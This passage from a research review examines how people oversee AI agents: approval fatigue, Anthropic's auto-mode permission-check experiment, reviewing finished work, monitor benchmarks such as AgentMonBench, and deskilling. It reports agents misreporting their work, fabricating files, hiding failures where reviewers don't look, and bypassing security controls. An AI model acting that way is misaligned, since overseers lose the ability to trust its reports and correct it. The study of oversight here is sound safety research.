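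Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied with a colleague in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). Their most serious objection is that the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns people whose automated helper breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, a valve failed while the helper kept working, and a good helper should make a broken valve easier to deal with.

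They also objected to the measure of awareness because it had operators judge how important various plant readings were, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure by pointing out that its scores had changed with the scenario and that it had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Those results show that it measures something, but not that operators knew the current state of the plant.

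The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties also fit poorly with the conclusion. They were consistent with the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning's slides list them as support for it. Wickens and colleagues thought this result deserved more weight. They added that the experiment did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference at failure, and they left open whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

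Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about nuclear plants, their finding offers little reassurance to the user with the report. The crews were professional operators following procedures, so they had some idea of what should come next. The user has less idea, because her agent makes up its plan as it goes.

### What is different about software

People understand less about actions they did not choose, and of the findings from cockpits and laboratories, this one is the most likely to apply to AI agents. An agent chooses its actions as well as carrying them out, and nothing about working in software requires the user to do the thinking she has delegated. Several other features of agents make her position harder than a pilot's.

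One reason people lose track is that the agent's work is spread over many applications. In a control room, each reading has a fixed place, so an operator learns where to look. The facts about the Leeds trip, however, are in two emails, a calendar entry, a railway site and a hotel site. Each looks fine by itself, so she can spot the mistake only by comparing them, and no single screen shows them all together.

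Agents also report in text. A supervisor can check a dial at a glance but has to read a running record, which may be hundreds of lines long by the end of an afternoon. Worse, the record lists only what the agent did, so it doesn't mention the second email, which the agent never opened and which would have exposed the error. Tools for reading long records may help with the length, but they can't summarise steps the agent didn't take.

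People supervising an AI agent also lack physical cues. A pilot may hear an engine change pitch or feel the aircraft tilt, and a plant operator may notice that a pump has gone quiet, even while looking at something else. There is no such signal when an agent pays for the wrong hotel room.

Projection may be the hardest level. An autopilot in a given mode follows fixed rules, so a trained pilot can usually predict what it will do next. An agent's next step depends on the text in its model's context at that moment, so its past behaviour is a weaker guide, as Summer Yue found.

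An agent can usually wait, though, so the user can forget details of the trip between two o'clock and six, as long as she can catch up from saved records when it matters.

Showing people more of what an agent is doing may not help them keep track of it. In research with plant operators, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report that showing operators more of what the automation was doing helped them when it ran individual components. They did not find the same benefit when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, which is much closer to what an agent does.

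### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing an agent like the user's. Dark patterns are page designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

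The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw eight by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. The recordings showed Operator's plan in text on one side and its actions on the other. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip ahead to object. Nobody had told them that the study was about manipulation.

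Overseeing the agent narrowed what participants saw. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed manipulative claims attached to the others. Two looked only at the browser tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised on a later visit to the site that they might be too small. After each task, participants were asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They answered no 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. This is a small gap in a small study, but it matches what participants described.

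This is a failure of perception, which remained intact for the people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The difference may be due to the display. A web page contains far more than anyone reads, and a person following an agent looks where it clicks.

Participants also had trouble understanding what the agent was doing. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why it had made a choice, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product. Eight said they switched back and forth between the plan and the actions, and often missed things because the screen changed so fast. The participants had no other work to do. Someone with a report to finish would probably do no better, though the study doesn't show how much worse they would do.

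Yet the overseers avoided more of the manipulation than people working alone did. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures avoidance improved in ten, stayed the same in four and got worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision moves a result by roughly nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the overseers. They often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so escaped designs they had not recognised. But in an earlier test without an overseer, Operator had already avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. Overseers avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time on those 11 designs, but only 25% to 82% of the time on the other five.

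Those five designs also caught most people who were working alone, and overseeing the agent still helped with four of them. The exception was a page that misled visitors into thinking they had to create an account. 40% of people working alone avoided it, compared with 25% of those overseeing Operator.

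## Approval requests that arrive during other work

Someone absorbed in a report may forget about her agent for an hour. An approval request doesn't depend on her remembering, because the agent stops and the software prompts her to decide. But the request arrives when the agent needs an answer, which is seldom when she has time to think, and it may be the fortieth that afternoon.

### From the agent's pause to the click

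Suppose the user has told her agent to ask before it pays for anything. The model then decides to pay for a room in Leeds on Monday night, and the software matches this action to her rule and holds it. Qoder's *permission policies*, the documentation for a coding agent, lists what happens next: the session goes idle, the software sends a notification, and the agent does nothing until an answer arrives. The agent carries on if the user approves, and she can attach a reason if she refuses.

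A person writing a report while an agent drafts her replies has to stop mid-sentence to read an approval request, decide, click, and find her place again. She can put the request off, but the agent isn't drafting her replies while it waits. Approving ends the interruption at once, while refusing takes more thought and probably leads to another request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said the requests defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

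An approval request often gives the supervisor little information to judge it by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some commands also look harmless but can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the script contains.

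People also answer a request less accurately when it interrupts them. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which software permissions were safe and which were malicious. Everyone had to pass a quiz before starting, so they all knew the right answers. They got 22.9% of the answers wrong when a permission warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, 8.8% when it appeared just after they had finished with the code, and 7.4% when they had no other task.

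In a second experiment, with 856 people online, the researchers showed a message from the Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software. Between 74% and 87% of people ignored it when it arrived while they were busy, for example typing or watching a video. Between 22% and 46% ignored it when it arrived at a breakpoint, a natural pause such as waiting for a page to load. Ignoring an approval request is safer than ignoring a security message, because the agent waits for an answer. The first experiment is more worrying for our user, since she wants the agent to get on with the job and so will probably stop mid-sentence to answer.

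### Why people stop reading

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. This is mostly useful, since it would be hard to work if the hundredth notification were as startling as the first. Approval requests easily cause habituation because the window and its two buttons are the same every time, and the action is almost always harmless.

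If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who approves them all unread is right 99.8% of the time and avoids all the reading. If the harmful one causes a fault with no visible signs, she won't find out about it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of its coding agent were approving 93% of requests at the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

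An approval rate alone can't show carelessness, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a user who read every word would approve 97% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

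People also admit to approving requests without reading them carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered survey questions about permissions for Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group, in which three of 16 people read requests carefully and 13 used the "Always Allow" button, which grants a standing permission, simply to make the requests go away.

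Still, three-quarters of practitioners said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be a sensible way to save attention if people still read enough of each request to notice the unusual ones.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous approval requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its approval requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and recorded the tester's answer.

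The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic permission check, which allows or blocks each agent action without asking the user. The check blocked 937, or 89.0%.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

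| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the testers or the check were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%). That is 800 more than the testers alone and six more than the check alone.

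A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and the testers rarely did that. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably the commands that the software misses also tend to look harmless to people.

The calculation applies to people who answer every request. Someone who saw only the few actions that the check couldn't settle would have more time and more reason to read each one.

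Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been fast clickers. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because even the testers who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. They may have brought the habit of approving requests quickly from their ordinary work.

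### How far to trust the figures

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a request and know better which commands are out of place, so the 13.6% figure is probably too low for them, though nobody has measured by how much.

Because each person saw only one planted command, the experiment also didn't measure how people behave after catching one. Someone who has just stopped an agent from wiping a disk would surely read the next few requests. The results apply to people who have had no such scare, as is normal when an agent works well.

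A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so judging a reviewer also requires knowing how many harmless commands it stopped. Anthropic doesn't report that number for the testers or the check in this experiment. It doesn't list the dangerous commands either, and the gap between the catch rates would have been smaller if those commands had been harder for software to recognise.

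Anthropic also had an interest in the results, which it published in the announcement that made its check the default for most Claude Code users. In October it said it would make the check the default in most of its Claude apps too. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, noted that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. But he accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour.

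That reading seems right. The exact rates are uncertain, but with a gap of 75 percentage points, they would have to be very wrong for careful people to do better than the software.

### A game full of threats

People catch far more threats when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send passwords to a stranger. The average player missed a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

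The game should make people look better at spotting threats than they would be in real supervision. Players knew that they were looking for threats, and they had no report to write. About 34% of the commands were threats, so players had little chance to become habituated, although misses did rise towards the end of a run. Wauters suggests that time pressure may have caused the rise.

The players succeeded partly by refusing more commands of every kind, including safe ones. They blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A user who refuses that often would keep an agent from finishing a task such as booking a train. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

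The game is most useful for showing which threats people miss even when they are paying attention. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that read files the agent should not have read. The command they missed most was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the request, including a line that sent data to an outside server. Paying attention therefore helps much less when the danger is in something the command refers to than when the command itself looks dangerous.

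### What a single request leaves out

The hotel booking is dangerous in the second way, since only the client's second email shows that the date is wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied harm that builds up over several steps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine.

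Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw different amounts of information.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
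| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. It made no difference in the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

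Better requests take longer to answer. Fifty short requests at 16 seconds each take about 14 minutes, and fifty of the fullest kind take nearly 28, not counting the time the user needs to return to her report. The volunteers also rated both of the fuller displays as much more demanding. She could handle requests like these only if there were far fewer of them.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no.

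Timing probably explains some of this. A plan usually arrives near the start, while the user is still thinking about the job she has just described, but a request to approve one action may arrive when she is half an hour into other work. Plans are also rarer, and a plan is easier to judge because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so she can compare it with what she wanted.

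Rejecting a plan is a normal part of agreeing on the work, and a user may do it because she prefers another approach. The 39% rejection rate therefore measures how often users wanted something changed. It doesn't show whether they would have caught dangerous steps, because nobody planted any in the plans.

Even so, the contrast is a reason for agents to request approval for larger pieces of work. According to the survey of agent products, the coding agent Devin already asks users to approve a plan instead of each step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. If the work can't be undone, the agent has to present the batch before acting. The user's agent could hold both payments and send one request showing the train, the room and the email it took the date from. That would interrupt her once and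 show her, next to the booking, which email the date came from, the fact most likely to remind her of the second email.

Approving a plan at two o'clock would not have had the same effect, because the plan would have repeated the Tuesday from her own instructions. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A system that requests approval only for plans needs to request it again when the agent departs from one.

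Having fewer requests doesn't by itself make people read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel errands much like our user's. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions.

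Another group first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but when a request for one of the seven excessive actions appeared, they approved it 67% of the time. In a third group, a model screened the actions and forwarded ten requests, and people approved 46% of the excessive ones. The 67% isn't strictly comparable, because people saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. But fewer requests did not lead to more refusals in either group.

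*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation that assumes each request makes the next approval more likely, and reaches the compatible conclusion that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. Grouping requests also creates the risk that one careless click approves the whole batch. It makes most sense for actions that belong together and that the user can judge by their result, like the train and the hotel. Bundling unrelated actions would only lengthen the requests she already skims.

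### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals could do harm well beyond the actions they allow. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by signs of user satisfaction. If a weak plan reads fluently, a tired user might accept it when an alert user would have rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour whatever led to it, such as confident summaries, fewer pauses, and plans simple enough to skim. Agents trained this way would give later users even less reason to look closely, and those users' approvals would be used in the next round of training.

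This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct work that someone has examined. In the worst case, the researchers suggest, a model could learn which failures people tend to notice and leave its problems where nobody looks.

They call the loop "potential", and their evidence concerns separate parts of it. They cite research in which chatbots sided with users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. In a study of real conversations with Claude, users gave good ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Other researchers caught agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files. This evidence shows that people sometimes reward output that is bad for their judgement and that agents sometimes hide failures, but not that approval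 clicks have entered a model's training and made the resulting agent harder to supervise.

Single requests would probably be a weak route for the effect. If users approve 97% of them, the developer learns almost nothing from an approval about whether the action was good. Plans are a likelier route, because users reject enough of them for a model to learn what gets accepted. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems in place of human ratings. They regard this as the loss of a human corrective, but it would also mean that models learn from fewer approvals given by tired users. They propose that developers compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people reviewed the work. Planted errors like those in Anthropic's experiment would provide that measure.

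Approvals can affect later requests even without training. Some researchers have built software that uses a user's past answers to determine which requests it can stop making. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only be a sign of fatigue. If our user approves forty payments without reading them, such software could let the next one through without asking her.

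## Checking the agent's work after returning to it

At half past five, after sending the report, the user opens the agent's panel. This seems a good time to supervise because she is at a breakpoint and can review the train, the room and the draft replies together instead of approving them one at a time.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. Eight said they would like to leave it running, do something else and come back to review its work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which software developers already worked this way, rarely watching coding agents live and relying more on checking the work afterwards.

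The drawback is that the agent has time to carry an early mistake into later work. By half past five, it has probably put the wrong date into a reply as well.

### What the reviewer has to reconstruct

To judge a finished task, the user has to reconstruct what she asked for, what the agent did, and what it assumed. Comparing only the first two can miss a mistake. Suppose she asked for a hotel room in Leeds for Tuesday's meeting, and the agent booked Monday night. The booking matches the request, but the meeting is no longer on Tuesday. She and the agent both assumed it was, and neither wrote that assumption down.

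People using Magentic-UI ran three tasks at once, and many of the finished results were wrong. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six of those runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

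These participants could also watch and intervene during a run, so they missed chances to catch the errors before the final review. Nine of the 12 complained that the record of the agent's steps was long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts, which made coming back to it difficult. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back". The record could also be wrong. One person read that three items were in the basket and believed it, but there were only two.

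### Silent faults in six programming tasks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch such errors. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, meaning that it passed every check but broke one of the written requirements.

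Participants had to pass checks before they could hand in a task. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

One task was to write a program that added up the charges on a member's account, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero. Another task was to write a program that merged overlapping classes in a timetable, and the agent's code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping.

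People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. Nine of 12 fixed the refunds but only one of 12 fixed the timetable, so the average would have been quite different with other faults. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got. The table gives the outcome for all 71 tasks.

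| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Almost everyone did some checking of their own. They mostly failed because they weren't looking for a particular error, and rerunning an example that already works will not reveal a fault in a case the example doesn't cover. The user would make the same mistake if she opened the hotel confirmation and checked only that it was genuine.

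Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. *Looks Fine to Me* treats a request simply to "check" as a general check, because the person still hasn't worked out what might be wrong. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands and found that they checked their own work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly found. These results suggest that an agent's warning is worth taking seriously, but that a user learns much less from a report of no problems.

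Checking the work was in some ways easier in the experiment than in the user's evening review. Participants had no competing task, had just read the requirements and could reopen them with a click. A third of their tasks contained a silent fault, far more than someone with a good agent would see, which may have made them more suspicious. But nothing of their own depended on the code, and one said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

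### Why confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent fault. Average confidence was 4.1 on the timetable task, which one of 12 people got right, and 4.5 on the refund task, which nine got right.

This makes sense if people base their confidence on whether the code looks plausible and the checks pass, since a silent fault changes neither. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, a gap of 32 percentage points between people's confidence in their ability to verify AI answers and their actual ability.

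Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent faults, up from 10 of 36, while their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to run their own checks, but more of those checks concerned the right requirement, and they understood the results better. Practice with the tasks may account for part of the gain.

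Participants were poor judges of whether the code was right, but they had some idea of whether they had checked it more carefully than usual. When asked to rate how thoroughly they had checked, the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point higher on the one they fixed. Tasks with a fixed fault also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, although that includes the time spent on the repair.

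### One visible failure, then one success

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

That would be worrying for anyone whose agent usually succeeds, but the evidence is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but such a small group could have included weak reviewers. Fading alertness also wouldn't by itself explain a rate as low as 9%. People fixed about 39% of silent faults that came before the visible failure, so if their alertness had merely worn off, they should have returned to roughly that rate.

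The first half of the suggestion is more plausible because it agrees with the 1993 flight simulator experiment, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability varied than when it was constant. It is also one reason to consider planting errors on purpose. But an improvement from 39% to 50% would still leave half the faults in place.

### The failures people expect to miss

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, examines the errors people meet in ordinary use, which programming tasks with planted faults don't show. The researchers started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI agents, several of them devoted to coding. With a language model's help, they found 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent handling a task in a way they didn't want, and sorted these complaints into 23 types.

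The most common complaint, in 15% of the reports, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In 13%, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 12% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10%, the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These percentages don't measure how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys them and can complain only about what they notice.

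The researchers then recruited 73 people who regularly delegated work to agents. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types, and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. The serious failures that people expected to miss included bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking.

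This finding reflects participants' opinions, because nobody tested whether they would have missed these failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Their ratings of how serious a failure was and how easily they would notice it may also have influenced each other, since a failure can seem more serious because it would go unnoticed. If the pattern holds in practice, though, a reviewer who deals with whatever she happens to notice will spend her time on the less important problems.

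People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but said they had never experienced it. The second group may include people who experienced the failure without noticing it, so the first group's ratings may make it seem easier to notice than it is.

Memory is also a weak basis for deciding what to check. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure. For example, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. So a user's estimate of how often her agent goes wrong also leaves out errors she noticed but forgot.

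Agents misreport their work, so Mittal and colleagues want reviewers to have evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as screenshots or short replays.

### Clearer records and the errors people still missed

A better summary might help when a long record is hard to review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the earlier sessions. Each person imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right.

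The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The cited summary described the result in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The checklist showed whether the agent had met each requirement of the task, then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium question, one assumption would be that the family wanted no guest passes.

| Design | Wrong answers people judged correctly | Right answers people judged correctly | Average time per task |
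|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each design had its own tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows a sound plan but hides how the agent carried out each step. The plan to search the mailbox for the client's email, find the date and book a room near the office is also sound, whether or not the agent carries it out correctly.

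Wu and colleagues had better results with a diagram. They turned finished runs into editable graphs of steps and data, and 20 regular users of agents understood the runs better and found more errors with the graphs than without them. Both findings can be true, because a graph can be better than no graph and still worse than a checklist. Wu and colleagues also found that people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. In the Leeds case, the user would have to compare the booking with her mail.

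Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. They tested it against the ordinary record with 12 new participants, who each judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The small gain came from recognising right answers. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

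They were faster at correctly rejecting an answer, though, taking 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 before. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. That comparison rests on 11 mistakes in each condition, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The ticks on the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's record even where it was mistaken, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A product would probably have the same problem, because software filling in the checklist would have to rely on much of the same record.

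The list of assumptions seems the most promising part. Participants in both studies valued it, and some used it to find errors. If the list included "meeting date taken from the client's first email", the user would know to check that date against what she remembers from lunch. But an agent is unlikely to list an assumption it hasn't recognised.

### Software that looks for unmentioned choices

A separate program might find such assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a set of tests for monitors, which are language models that examine an agent's work and flag decisions for the user to check. The set has three parts of 100 cases each, all concerning software.

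In one part, the researchers deleted several requirements from a programming project's description, and the monitor had to find the important choices in the code that the description no longer specified. In another, they made five changes to a project's code that contradicted its description but passed all its existing tests. These changes are silent faults like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The remaining part comes closest to an evening review. It uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The researchers cut each session off just before the objection. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's confirmation and point to the evidence for it.

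Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. The models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, when they read the sessions in their original form. When software grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed it, the range rose to 37% to 61%. The grouping also helped most models on the other two parts, but even the best missed many of the deleted requirements and altered behaviours.

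For three models that the researchers examined more closely, the average success rate with the original sessions fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest third. But when these models failed with the organised version, the evidence was always in the text they had received, and they had failed to interpret it correctly. The same was true of the five participants who didn't recognise a fault that their own tests had exposed.

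The scores probably understate what a monitor could do at the end of 2026. Six of the eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning off, and the other two ran with it set low. OpenAI's models were from the GPT-5.6 generation, which GPT-6 has since replaced.

In the main tests, each monitor was told there was something to find. In practice most runs contain nothing worth raising, so false alarms matter too. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions with a decision that warranted the user's attention and 50 without. With the organised version, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision but also 84% of those without, which makes its alerts nearly useless. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16%.

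Even at those rates, most alerts would be false if important decisions were rare. If five runs in every hundred contained one, GLM-5.3 would flag about three of those five and about 15 of the other 95, so roughly five in six alerts would be false. A user who saw that many false alerts would soon treat all alerts like routine approval requests.

Sun and colleagues also built a review tool into the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex without the tool reported that a test of a live connection had passed, although the test had only reused a stored reply. With the tool, Codex told the user that the live connection was untested. The tool exposed the important issue in all five tasks, but the researchers had chosen these known problems in advance and ran each task only once with the tool and once without it.

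AgentMonBench doesn't test whether people act on a monitor's reports. A monitor that reads only the agent's record also couldn't find the client's second email, because the agent never opened it. The monitor could still report that the agent took the meeting date from one email and didn't look for a later one. The user would then open her mail with a particular error in mind, unlike most of the people who missed the silent faults in the Python code.

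## How the skills needed to step in decline

An agent booking a trip may warn the user that it took the meeting date from a single email. The warning is useful only if she can work out what else might be wrong, and she may find that harder after the agent has booked all her trips for a few years.

People use the word "deskilling" for three different problems. The user may lose an ability through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. A younger colleague who has had an agent since starting work may never learn the ability. Either of them may also lose track of a particular case, so that they know how to plan a trip but not what has been planned for this one. Losing track of a case can happen in an afternoon, while skill decay usually takes months or years. A clear record of the agent's steps would help someone catch up on the Leeds trip, but it wouldn't teach them how to plan a trip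 themselves.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots who use automation don't stop flying, but they watch the automation instead of flying by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether watching is enough to keep their skills. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away parts of the automation.

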